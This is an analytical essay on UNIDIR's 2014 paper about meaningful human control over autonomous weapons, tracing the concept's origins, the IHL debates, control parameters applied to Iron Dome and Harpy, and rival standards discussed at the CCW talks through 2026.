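# UNIDIR's 2014 paper on meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

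## Where the paper came from

Meaningful human control is the idea that people must keep a sufficient quality of control over weapons or the attacks made with them. The phrase has no agreed definition. It comes up mostly in arguments about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. States began talks on such weapons in Geneva in May 2014, and later that year the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a nine-page paper on whether meaningful human control could help structure those talks.

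UNIDIR published *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* in 2014 as No. 2 in its UNIDIR Resources series. UNIDIR's catalogue lists only the year, but a footnote in the paper cites a blog post of 9 July 2014, so the paper came out after that date. By 25 November, *UNIDIR White Paper on Meaningful Human Control* (2014), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described it as recently published.

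UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN. The General Assembly set it up in 1980, partly to assist disarmament negotiations with factual studies. Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, pay for nearly everything the institute does. In a report that the United Nations (2014) circulated that July, UNIDIR's director wrote that donors earmarked about 85 per cent of its annual income for particular projects. The Netherlands and Switzerland funded this paper. The views in it are UNIDIR's alone and don't necessarily reflect those of the UN or the sponsors.

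### Autonomous weapons, the loop and the law

Some weapons that armed forces already had in 2014 illustrate the argument. The crew of a Reaper drone sit far from the aircraft but order every missile launch, so the drone is remotely controlled and its weapons aren't autonomous. With a sensor-fused weapon, someone chooses an area and fires the weapon over it. Its sensors search that area for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. In a May 2014 briefing for diplomats, the British campaign group Article 36 pointed out that after launch the commander can't choose which object it strikes, and that a tractor or a school bus might also match.

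People often sort weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon waits for a person to order each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can step in. These labels are convenient but lack detail. Article 36 gave the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop, but it would be odd to call what they do control.

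The law matters here because it already asks people to make judgements. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules that come up constantly in this debate:

- Distinction: attackers must tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and direct attacks only at the former.
- Proportionality: the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect.
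- Precautions in attack: those who plan and carry out an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

No formula settles the second of these, and the other two also depend heavily on the circumstances around the target at the time. If the weapon selects its target from sensor data after the commander has stopped monitoring the situation, it is fair to ask who is applying the rules.

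The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. Boulanin and Grip explain in *Humanitarian arms control* that the treaty is meant to prohibit or restrict weapons that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate.

### How "human control" became "meaningful"

Supporters and opponents of more autonomy were both talking about "human control" before anyone added the word "meaningful". UNIDIR's short history of the phrase starts with the Berlin Statement of October 2010, which came out of an experts' workshop convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). UNIDIR quotes its warning about "the loss of human control". In the full text, which is on the same page as ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), those words come at the end of a long footnote and describe a nightmare that arms control might help prevent. The principle in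 the body of the statement is that machines should not decide on the use of force and that at least one person must answer for each such decision, so the experts were not yet asking for human control. The statement passed by majority vote, with 21 named endorsers, and some participants disputed both its wording and its politics.

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. The directive uses "human control" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also spoke of human control, and applied it to what it called the critical functions of a weapon: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In March 2014 it brought together 21 states and 13 independent experts to discuss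 autonomous weapons, and the ICRC (2014) reported that there was no internationally agreed definition of such a weapon.

UNIDIR credits the group Article 36 with coining the full phrase "meaningful human control", citing its April 2013 commentary on British policy. (The group shares its name with an article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons.) The commentary grew out of a contradiction in that policy. On 26 March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human. According to the note, that would be entirely legal, provided the system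 could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), set the two side by side. The trouble with the minister's promise was that almost anything could satisfy it. Somebody always sets the parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and Article 36 thought that this alone was clearly not enough. Hence "meaningful", and hence a list of minimum requirements:

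- Information: the operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why a given object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, immediately and in the longer term.
- Action: a person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- Accountability: those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36 applied all this to each attack. One attack might cover several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful once a weapon was carrying out several attacks that each needed a fresh assessment of the target and its surroundings. In a later briefing, the group explained that this was because IHL requires commanders to make legal judgements about individual attacks.

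The phrase had a political purpose from the beginning. Article 36 had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, and it wanted a treaty that would require meaningful human control and prohibit weapons that could not meet that requirement. In a memorandum for delegates to the November 2013 CCW meeting, and an updated one for the May 2014 meeting, it presented "sufficient" and "appropriate" as acceptable alternatives to "meaningful" and invited states to begin by explaining how they controlled the weapons they already had.

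### UNIDIR's project and its first paper

UNIDIR took up the subject the same spring, holding a seminar on lethal autonomous robots on 23 May 2013 that was meant to get human rights and disarmament practitioners talking to each other. Later that year it gave a briefing alongside the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and in December it convened an expert meeting on armed drones and robots with the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. A three-day meeting in March 2014 brought together specialists in law, ethics, artificial intelligence and military strategy. That meeting led to Paper No. 1, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, which UNIDIR published in May 2014.

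Its main point is that autonomy is a property of functions, not objects. A machine might navigate by itself while a person chooses the target, and its operators might be able to switch the autonomy on or off. Asking whether a weapon is autonomous is therefore not very useful until you add "in relation to what function?" Many more people object to a vehicle that decides to use force than to one that finds its own way.

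Whether a weapon's autonomy is acceptable depends on more than which function is autonomous. UNIDIR listed seven variables, drawing on unpublished work by Kristian Hammond, a member of the expert group. They include how far a system makes its own plans or seeks approval for them, how predictable it is, how good its sensors are, and what limits there are on where it operates. The paper's best illustration is weapons like the Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that shoots down incoming missiles, which the US Navy had used since 1980. Such systems fire with very little or no human control in real time, yet almost nobody was campaigning against them. UNIDIR's explanation was that they are defensive, aim at objects and not people, and work in uncluttered surroundings. Most people would judge the same degree of autonomy differently in a crowded city.

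There may also have been little debate for thirty years because people would rather not know, so the lack of debate is weak evidence that the public accepts the Phalanx. But the example seriously weakens the case for drawing a legal line at some degree of autonomy, since many such lines would prohibit the Phalanx.

That is one reason UNIDIR warned states against early technical definitions. It also expected drafting to be slow, because incompatible definitions were already in circulation and labels were applied inconsistently. The Royal Air Force called its Brimstone anti-tank missile "fully autonomous", while observers disagreed about whether one family of rocket-defence systems ran automatically or had a human in the loop for every engagement. Worse, a definition based on technical features might be easy to get around later. UNIDIR suggested that states first work out which functions worried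 them and define terms afterwards if they still needed to.

Because the technology keeps changing, UNIDIR suggested in the closing pages that regulation could focus on people. It suspected that the issue of greatest concern might be "the appropriate, legal and responsible role of humans" in decisions to use force. It doubted that "in the loop" and "on the loop" captured that role, and borrowed Article 36's fire-button example to show why. It then spent half a page on meaningful human control, again crediting Article 36, and noted that the approach focuses on human responsibilities rather than trying to keep up with technical capabilities. The second paper in effect expands on that half page.

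### May to November 2014

The CCW's first Meeting of Experts on autonomous weapons ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. Delegations from 87 countries took part, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, along with campaigners, academics and UN bodies. The meeting was informal, with no negotiations. It covered technical questions, ethics, law and military operations, and participants disagreed on basic points in most of these areas. France and the United States thought it too early to define the weapons, while Austria and Germany wanted a more substantive definition. On the first day, UNIDIR told delegations to concentrate on critical functions, much as it had argued in paper No. 1.

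Meaningful human control drew support at the talks. Boulanin and Grip list Austria, Germany and Sweden among the states that wanted to keep such control over decisions to use lethal force, and Horowitz and Scharre (2015) recalled it as a major theme. UNIDIR, citing the chair's report, wrote that many states had welcomed the concept as a useful basis for discussion, while others thought it needed further development and study. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reported on the meeting, named India, the United States and Pakistan as doubters.

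In the same month UNIDIR held its own meeting on meaningful human control, and paper No. 2 drew on it. The paper thanks fifteen participants by name and others who asked to stay anonymous. Ten of the fifteen had also belonged to the March expert group, among them Hammond, the philosopher Patrick Lin, the international lawyer Noam Lubell, and John Borrie and Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR. The other five included the military ethicist George Lucas and Rob Sparrow, a founder of ICRAC who had endorsed the Berlin Statement.

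Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, was at both meetings. UNIDIR was examining a concept it had taken from his campaign group, so its paper is not independent confirmation that Article 36 was right. UNIDIR was open about this, listing Moyes in the acknowledgements and stating in the text where the phrase came from.

The collaboration continued in public on 16 October 2014, when UNIDIR held a lunchtime event during the First Committee's session in New York. The programme is UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014). Moyes spoke on control over individual attacks, Hanne Eggen Røislien of the Norwegian Cyber Force on cyberweapons, and Borrie on catastrophic accidents in complex systems. A Swiss ambassador helped open the event and a Dutch diplomat closed it. Reaching Critical Will's *Calendar of Events for First Committee 2014* (2014) lists UNIDIR and Article 36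 as joint organisers.

When the CCW's member states met in November, they agreed to hold another expert meeting in April 2015, this time for five days. Russia doubted that the talks should continue. The Netherlands, which was helping to fund UNIDIR's project, asked for more work on meaningful human control in the targeting process.

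## The paper's case for meaningful human control

UNIDIR saw two possible uses for the phrase "meaningful human control". It could frame the talks by giving people a shared way to describe the problem, which would shape the questions they asked and the answers they considered. It might also one day become the basis of an explicit international norm. A norm would have to be more precise than a frame, because commanders would need to know from it what is allowed, while a frame only has to get people talking about the same thing.

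### Control over what?

Article 36 had meant control over individual attacks, but by 2014 people often used the phrase without saying what was to be controlled. UNIDIR therefore listed three possibilities: weapon systems, the critical functions of autonomous weapons, or individual attacks. It thought each of these, and perhaps others, could be valid as long as people made clear which one they meant.

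The choice of what people must control makes a big difference, though UNIDIR didn't work through an example. A sensor-fused weapon, for instance, picks its own target within an area that a commander has chosen. If people must control the weapon system, it probably passes, because someone tested it, chose it and decided when and where to fire. If they must control the critical functions, it fails, because sensors select the target. If they must control the attack, whether it passes depends on the circumstances. Article 36 reasoned that when the search area is small and fixed and the search is short, a commander can know what else is there and judge the risk to civilians. With a wider area or a longer search, the same weapon might fail.

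Requiring control over each attack also has a weakness, because someone has to decide where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 36 wanted states to discuss this. If a government could call a day of strikes across a whole province one attack, it could meet the requirement with almost no human control. In April 2014, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked for something slightly different, meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack. A lenient reader could take that to cover only the launch, not what the weapon did afterwards.

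### Two meanings of control

UNIDIR called "meaningful" an inherently subjective word. It might, for instance, refer to whether a person has enough time to intervene, use judgement, override the weapon or call off the attack.

People disagree more about what "control" means. Some take it to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision, especially the decision to attack a given target. Others think people can exercise enough control in advance by designing a system that works reliably and predictably, without anyone having to approve each attack. UNIDIR cited the American directive and the British minister's promise as versions of this second view.

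UNIDIR pointed out that whether "meaningful human control" rules out weapons that choose their own targets depends on how one understands each word. Many people assume the phrase does rule them out, but a government could take it to mean good design, endorse it, and keep buying weapons that campaigners believed the government had renounced.

Neither meaning is safe by itself. In Article 36's fire-button example, a person approves every shot but knows nothing about the target, so the approval involves no judgement. Even good information may not be enough. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) recounts how the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system reportedly showed, correctly, that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, who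 were under stress and expected an attack, mistook it for a descending combat aircraft. With control by design, designers can't know the circumstances of an attack that happens years later, yet the law requires people to judge those circumstances.

UNIDIR still preferred "meaningful human control" to descriptions of humans as in or on the loop. It considered "control" more precise than "loop" and less passive than "judgment", and it liked the phrase's emphasis on quality and the implication that humans are responsible for each attack. The claim about precision is hard to accept, because UNIDIR had just described two incompatible meanings of "control". The point about quality is stronger, because calling control meaningful naturally raises the question of whether it is enough, and knowing a person's position in the loop isn't enough to tell.

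### Four advantages and seven questions

UNIDIR saw four advantages in using meaningful human control as a frame. It gives governments and the public a common language, whatever their technical knowledge. It starts from a goal they may share, keeping some form of control over all weapons, so nobody has to predict how robotics and artificial intelligence will develop. It is consistent with IHL, which implies some human judgement and explicitly assigns responsibility. It also allows for consideration of ethics, human-machine interaction and the "dictates of the public conscience", which IHL recognises but narrower approaches tend to neglect.

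The first two advantages seem real. The appeal to IHL is weaker than it might appear, since a principle can be consistent with the law without the law requiring it. In *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, Boillot (2014) argued on behalf of Article 36 that existing law implies human control, but acknowledged that the law does not explicitly require it. A state satisfied with existing law can agree with all of this and see no need for anything new. The concept is broad enough to include ethics and public conscience, but that breadth also allows both meanings of "control".

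Before the phrase could support a norm, UNIDIR thought, states would have to address questions such as these:

1. What do "meaningful", "human" and "control" mean, and how does the phrase differ from "human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the positions around the loop?
2. What must people control: the weapon, each attack or something else?
3. What parameters would provide assurance that people are in fact exercising control?
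4. Military control includes gathering intelligence, identifying the target, weighing proportionality and deciding to attack. Is meaningful human control equally necessary at every stage?
5. Would the norm raise questions about weapons that already exist?
6. How can people exercise control when communication with the weapon is impossible, lost or jammed?
7. How can they maintain it when two equally advanced opponents fight at machine speed, too fast for humans to follow or intervene?

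The last two are especially awkward because autonomy is most useful to armed forces where control is hardest. One answer to lost communications is to make the weapon stop. SIPRI reports that Israel's Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles, apparently shuts down if it is mounted on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with its operator. This rule is clear, but it gives the enemy a good reason to jam the link.

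Human control is harder to maintain when a weapon must react very quickly. SIPRI cites an estimate that a protection system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. Nobody can approve a shot that quickly. The crew can decide when to switch the system on and can shut it down if something goes wrong, but they depend on the designers for each individual shot. A norm requiring human approval of every shot would rule out such systems.

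### Eight parameters, each with a doubt

UNIDIR listed eight parameters that shape human control to show what it might consist of in practice. It raised doubts about nearly all of them and set no minimum standard for any.

UNIDIR's paper begins with the weapon's function, because control depends first on knowledge. Operators and commanders need to understand what the weapon does, and to know enough about the situation on the ground to tell whether it suits the attack. If the critical functions become autonomous, however, a machine makes that assessment, and it's unclear who is accountable for effects the commander didn't intend. The paper recommended studying how people oversee systems like Phalanx and Iron Dome, to find out why these had caused so little concern. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode 2021), a later study of 28 air defence systems, reported that decades of developing and using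 automated features had gradually diminished meaningful human control in specific situations, perhaps without people noticing.

Limits on space would confine a weapon to certain environments. UNIDIR thought such limits reasonable but doubted they were realistic, because armed forces have always repurposed weapons when the need arose.

Limits on time have two precedents, both in rules on mines. In a 1907 Hague convention (text published by the U.S. Department of State), states banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. The second precedent is in the CCW itself. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* requires that, of every 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft, no more than 100 fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and no more than one still works after 120 days.

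UNIDIR imagined a similar rule for autonomy, under which a weapon would have to return to direct human control or be redeployed after the expected length of its mission. But an armed force might reactivate the weapon at the end of each period, and it would be hard to verify that a weapon out of communication range had stopped. These doubts seem justified, as a software timer can be restarted, unlike a mine that has blown itself up. The Hague precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the convention applied only if every belligerent had joined it. According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it influenced customary law on sea mines.

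Predictability depends largely on function, space and time. A weapon that behaves predictably at sea may not do so in a city, and behaviour that a programmer expects may surprise a commander. UNIDIR also distinguished predictable actions from predictable outcomes. A sensor-fused weapon's actions are predictable, but whether it hits a tank or a school bus depends on what is in the area.

More autonomy might be acceptable against equipment than against people. UNIDIR doubted this because, as with space, armed forces may not stick to the intended use, and because an attack on equipment in a town can severely harm civilians. People might also accept more autonomy in a stationary weapon that defends a site than in a mobile one that searches for targets. UNIDIR wondered what standard would ensure that even the stationary weapon could distinguish targets and judge proportionality as IHL requires.

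The last two parameters concern the rules around a weapon more than control over it. One is the standard of compliance. Armed forces expect soldiers to obey IHL every time, and those who fail to may face consequences. No machine works perfectly every time, and a machine can't face consequences. This raises the questions of whether states would accept a lower standard for machines and whether it would be legal to use a weapon knowing that it will sometimes violate IHL. The landmine protocol suggests that states can agree on a failure rate when they want to. But selecting an unlawful target is a different kind of failure from not self-destructing on schedule, so agreement on mines may not make it easier to agree on a rate for weapons that select targets.

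The other is verification, for which UNIDIR proposed little. It asked which reporting and accountability arrangements existed for current weapons, whether states were likely to extend them to more autonomous ones, and whether more countries would publish policies as the United States had.

The eight items on the list are not independent, since predictability follows largely from other items. Later writers have proposed shorter lists. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, recommends a test with three factors: time, geography and discernment.

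### Iron Dome and Harpy

Two weapons named in UNIDIR's footnotes are good test cases for the list. Iron Dome is an Israeli system that shoots down rockets. Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (July 2014) held that autonomous weapons did not generally exist, but described Harpy as a notable exception.

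The comparison below applies the eight parameters to information others have published about Harpy and Iron Dome since UNIDIR's paper. UNIDIR did not make this comparison. Most of the Harpy details come from *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), for which Watts and Bode had to rely partly on the manufacturer's publicity. The Iron Dome details come from SIPRI and from Ahronheim's *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (2018).

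| Parameter | Iron Dome | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Calculates where rockets will land and intercepts those heading for populated areas | Searches for radar signals on pre-set frequencies and destroys the source |
| Space | Batteries near Israeli cities; interceptors reach 4 to 70 km | A loitering area set before launch; range of 200 km |
| Time | Seconds for each engagement | Up to nine hours in the air |
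| Predictability | Flight path is a simple criterion, but gunfire can resemble a rocket | A radar signal is a narrow criterion, but the surroundings may change after launch |
| Target | Projectiles in flight | Radars, with a risk to anyone nearby |
| Role | Waits for a threat | Goes looking for a target |
| Compliance | Few civilian objects match the target; false alarms remain possible | The user must judge the risk to civilians before launch |
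| Verification | Little public information on when crews approve each launch | Unclear whether anyone has fielded it in an autonomous mode |

Iron Dome and Harpy can both pick individual targets from sensor data, and both attack objects, so they differ little in function or type of target and more in space, time and role. An Iron Dome crew has to know what is happening in the sky now, while a Harpy user has to judge at launch what may be near a radar many kilometres away several hours later. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that the mobility, range and loitering time of such weapons make it harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. Bode and Watts want a treaty and published the study in collaboration with Article 36, but their reasoning doesn't depend on their politics.

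Iron Dome and Aegis, UNIDIR's two examples of accepted defensive systems, mostly respond to threats that come to them. "Stationary" is the wrong word for what makes them more acceptable, because Israel moves Iron Dome batteries to protect them, as CEPA's *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards* points out, and Aegis is on warships.

The list oversimplifies the role of time, because a short engagement helps the commander foresee its effects but leaves little time to think. On the night of 25 March 2018, Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets from Gaza. Israel's air defence chief said that the crew had five seconds to decide and that the battery commander decided properly. The chief said there was no human or technical error, and that operators had set the system to be very sensitive because of unrest in the area. Ahronheim put the number of interceptors at 10. Gross, in *$1 million worth of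 Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, put it at about 20, and reported that thousands of people ran to shelters and that Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions. The outcome was a surprise even though the system had worked as set. The commander knew far more than the person with the fire button, but had only five seconds to question what the screen showed.

The eight parameters also omit a person's power to stop an attack, which is probably the most important difference between Iron Dome and the original Harpy. Iron Dome's crew can require human approval for each launch, or let the system fire and step in to stop it. SIPRI lists only a fully autonomous mode for the original Harpy. If the enemy switches off the radar, the Harpy breaks off its attack and goes back to circling, so the attack can end without any human decision. UNIDIR mentioned a person's power to stop an attack only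 when discussing what "meaningful" might mean.

Verification looks difficult for both, because an inspector could take apart a weapon that can operate with or without a human in the loop and still not know how its owner meant to use it. According to SIPRI, the Harpy NG, a newer version of Harpy, is such a weapon. *HARPY NG* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI offers either mode as an option for a smaller anti-radar munition.

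Overall, Harpy is further from meaningful human control than Iron Dome under these parameters. States seem to have judged them similarly. SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves, all Israeli. Germany, Britain and the United States had each started developing such weapons and abandoned them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. But the parameters can't show whether Harpy falls below an acceptable minimum, because UNIDIR didn't assign them weights or thresholds.

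### Does the phrase need a definition?

UNIDIR thought that meaningful human control perhaps didn't need a definition, because international humanitarian law instruments contain widely shared concepts that they don't define, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects". The landmine protocol supports this point. It prohibits mines that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" and never defines either term.

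The rest of the protocol supports the paper's case less well. It gives a three-part definition of indiscriminate use, which is closely related to UNIDIR's second example. One article contains fifteen definitions, including one of "remote control" as "control by commands from a distance". The protocol also sets the 30-day and 120-day limits. The drafters could leave "unnecessary suffering" undefined because they had also written specific rules that didn't depend on it. Meaningful human control would need similar rules alongside it, because if it were the only rule, every question of compliance would depend on what it meant.

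People who disagree about unnecessary suffering can at least agree that they are talking about injuries and whether a military purpose justifies them. Disagreement about meaningful human control extends to the central case, a weapon that selects its own targets. Some people think the phrase excludes such a weapon, while others think the weapon can be under human control if its designers did their work well. States can debate for years without resolving that, but they could hardly apply a norm until they did.

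UNIDIR also observed that Britain and the United States already had policies requiring human control or human judgement, so some states accepted part of the idea. This is weak evidence, because the two countries used different words and Article 36 had found that almost anything could satisfy the British promise.

UNIDIR concluded that, at this early stage, meaningful human control was "an approach to discussing" increasingly autonomous weapons, "not a solution" to the technical, legal, moral and regulatory questions about them. Its benefit was to shift discussion from speculation about future technology to what people expect of those who develop and use it. UNIDIR believed that regulation would have to come mainly from a social and political process, so it wanted a principle that the public, the media and governments could all understand. The usefulness of this approach would depend on whether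 states were willing to work through the hard questions.

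## Rival approaches and objections

UNIDIR compared meaningful human control with two other ideas from the May 2014 meeting. One was to judge autonomous weapons by how predictably they comply with international humanitarian law, and the other was to require that a person intend every killing. A third rival, the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", was mentioned only in a footnote to that comparison but has mattered more since.

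### Predictable compliance with the law

States have already agreed on rules for using weapons, and those rules reflect both military needs and ethical concerns. People who favour predictable compliance see no reason to reopen these questions for each new technology. They would only check whether a given weapon can follow the rules. In theory, engineers can measure that before anyone uses the weapon and compare the result with how well human soldiers do.

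That comparison could be awkward for supporters of human control. The crew of the Vincennes made a terrible mistake even though their screens showed the right data. If tests showed that a weapon mistakenly attacked civilians half as often as trained soldiers did, insisting on human control of each attack would lead to more civilian deaths, and supporters would have to explain what justified them.

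UNIDIR doubted that tests could establish this. Conditions in a test may not match those at the time and place of an attack. The results would also probably come from state-of-the-art weapons, while others would build similar ones and commanders might modify theirs in battle. UNIDIR expected these copies and modified weapons to comply less well. That is probably true, but the same objection applies to any standard, since someone who copies a weapon can also leave out the human controls.

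A more serious objection concerns data. No sensor can detect whether someone is a combatant, so the software needs proxies, measurable data that stand in for the legal judgement. UNIDIR asked whether an algorithm that counted all males aged 15 to 45 as combatants would be acceptable. It thought this would build into software the already controversial practice of signature strikes, in which attackers target people for their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are. A weapon could do very well in tests by identifying males of that age with 99 per cent accuracy and still kill a great many civilians. Somebody has to decide whether the proxy is a fair reading of the law, because a test that uses the proxy can't settle that.

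UNIDIR's remaining objection would stand even if the tests were perfect. This approach assumes that IHL, which is what states managed to negotiate, captures every ethical concern. It leaves little room for new concerns that autonomous weapons might raise, or for human rights and the dictates of the public conscience. The objection won't persuade a government that thinks only agreed law should bind it. But governments met in Geneva partly to decide whether the agreed law was enough, so they could hardly assume that it was.

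### Human intent

The other idea UNIDIR compared was that no machine should kill unless a person intended it. UNIDIR thought this captured a general feeling that automated killing is somehow wrong. A person who decides on an attack has a reason for it and can be asked to justify it, but when a machine kills someone in error, the victim's family has nobody to ask, however rare such errors are.

The requirement for meaningful human control is too strict if taken literally. UNIDIR described it as the principle that no human life should end "with no person ever intending this result". But international humanitarian law allows attacks in which commanders expect, but don't intend, to kill some civilians, as long as the harm isn't excessive. The requirement works better as a rule about decisions to attack.

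It is unclear whose intent counts. UNIDIR listed the designer, programmer, manufacturer, commander and operator, and asked whether design and programming alone could express intent. If they could, every autonomous weapon would meet the requirement, because people write the software for all of them. UNIDIR also asked what evidence would prove intent. A launch order shows that a commander wanted an attack, but not how much the commander knew about who the attack would kill. Someone who launches a Harpy intends to destroy enemy radars but not any particular one, and whether that is enough depends on how specific the intent must be.

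### Do both ideas fit inside meaningful human control?

UNIDIR claimed that meaningful human control covers both predictability and intent, so supporters of all three ideas already had common ground. This describes the discussion well. Nobody can control a weapon without knowing roughly what it will do. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected for this reason when a draft dropped the requirement that the weapons' effects be adequately predictable.

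The draft came from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that took over the talks in 2017. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, Pakistan told the group on 2 September that people can judge a weapon's expected effects only if they can anticipate its behaviour. The day before, according to another United Nations transcript, Norway wanted people to be able to direct and limit a weapon so that its effects stay in line with the intentions of the chain of command.

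But the three ideas can still lead to different rules. Suppose a weapon complies with IHL in every test and every battle, but nobody can supervise or stop it after launch. It passes the test of predictable compliance, fails if meaningful human control requires supervision, and passes the intent test only if the launch order was enough. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, use "maximalist" for the view that such a weapon should be illegal even though it obeys the law of war. Anyone who believes that compliance is enough has to reject that view. UNIDIR's claim is therefore sound if meaningful human control is used as a frame for discussion, but mostly wrong if it is used as a norm.

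### The American standard

The Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09 in 2023 and kept its standard of appropriate levels of human judgment. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The appropriate level varies with the weapon, the mission, the surroundings and even the function within a weapon. A system that shoots down drones under heavy attack may need less human input at the time than a loitering munition in a city.

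The directive also sets practical requirements. Horowitz and Scharre's list includes hardware and software safeties, realistic tests against opponents who adapt, time limits, protection against tampering, and training. Operators must have an interface they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Much of this overlaps with UNIDIR's parameters.

Mako and Al-Thani find three arguments in every American intervention at the GGE. The first is that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that fixed standards of control could handicap armed forces against enemies who accept no such limits. The third is that people remain accountable because commanders set the mission, operators step in when necessary and lawyers review the weapon beforehand.

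In March 2026, the GGE was discussing a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026), written for Reaching Critical Will, reports that the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that this was not enough to protect civilians or uphold international law.

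The United States gave a fuller explanation on 1 September, in a session that the United Nations also transcribed automatically. It argued that IHL requires people to make certain judgements in good faith, based on the information they have at the time. In its view, control is how people put those judgements into effect, and it can be indirect, as with the automated controls that armed forces have built into weapons for decades. The United States therefore saw judgement and control as parts of complying with the law and rejected treating them as legal standards in themselves. It added that the group had never agreed on the term "human control".

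This position is coherent because a limit on where a weapon may fire can put a commander's decision into effect without anyone supervising the weapon, and may do so more reliably than a tired operator. Pakistan identified the weakness in the March wording by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A careful and sincere commander may still release a weapon that nobody can redirect when a bus drives into the area. The objection has less force against the September statement, in which the Americans agreed that people must give effect to their judgements through control. Pakistan itself remarked that the two sides might be closer than they seemed.

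A harder problem for the American standard is that human judgement can become a formality. Mako and Al-Thani, who see advantages in the flexible approach, relay reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of human targets in the first phase of the Gaza war. Operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and about 10 per cent of the targets were reportedly errors. At that pace, one person could approve 10,000 targets in roughly 56 hours, including about 1,000 errors if the reviewer caught none.

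Lavender is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because people authorised the strikes, so the reports are not evidence about what happens when a weapon selects targets itself. They do show that a requirement for human judgement may guarantee little when nobody sets a minimum for it. The same is true of a requirement for human control that a click can satisfy. Mako and Al-Thani recommend minimum review protocols, systems that better explain their outputs, and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

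### Too weak or too strict?

At the May 2014 meeting, the United States complained that meaningful human control didn't capture the full range of human activity in developing, acquiring, deploying and using autonomous weapons. Supporters have since accepted this point. The European Union, for example, told the GGE in September 2026 that people must retain judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle. This answers the complaint, but it also strengthens the view that good design provides enough control.

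Acheson writes in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity* that in 2014 Pakistan thought meaningful human control might be a "weak" position if states adopted it as an alternative to a ban, and useful only if it led to a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons.

Later events partly support this. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed draft elements that could support rules on meaningful human control, but complained that states had not addressed autonomous weapons that target people. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for prohibitions on both autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. A rule about control would achieve only the second prohibition. Pakistan nevertheless defended "human judgement and control" against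 weaker wording at the September session, so it evidently came to see some value in the concept.

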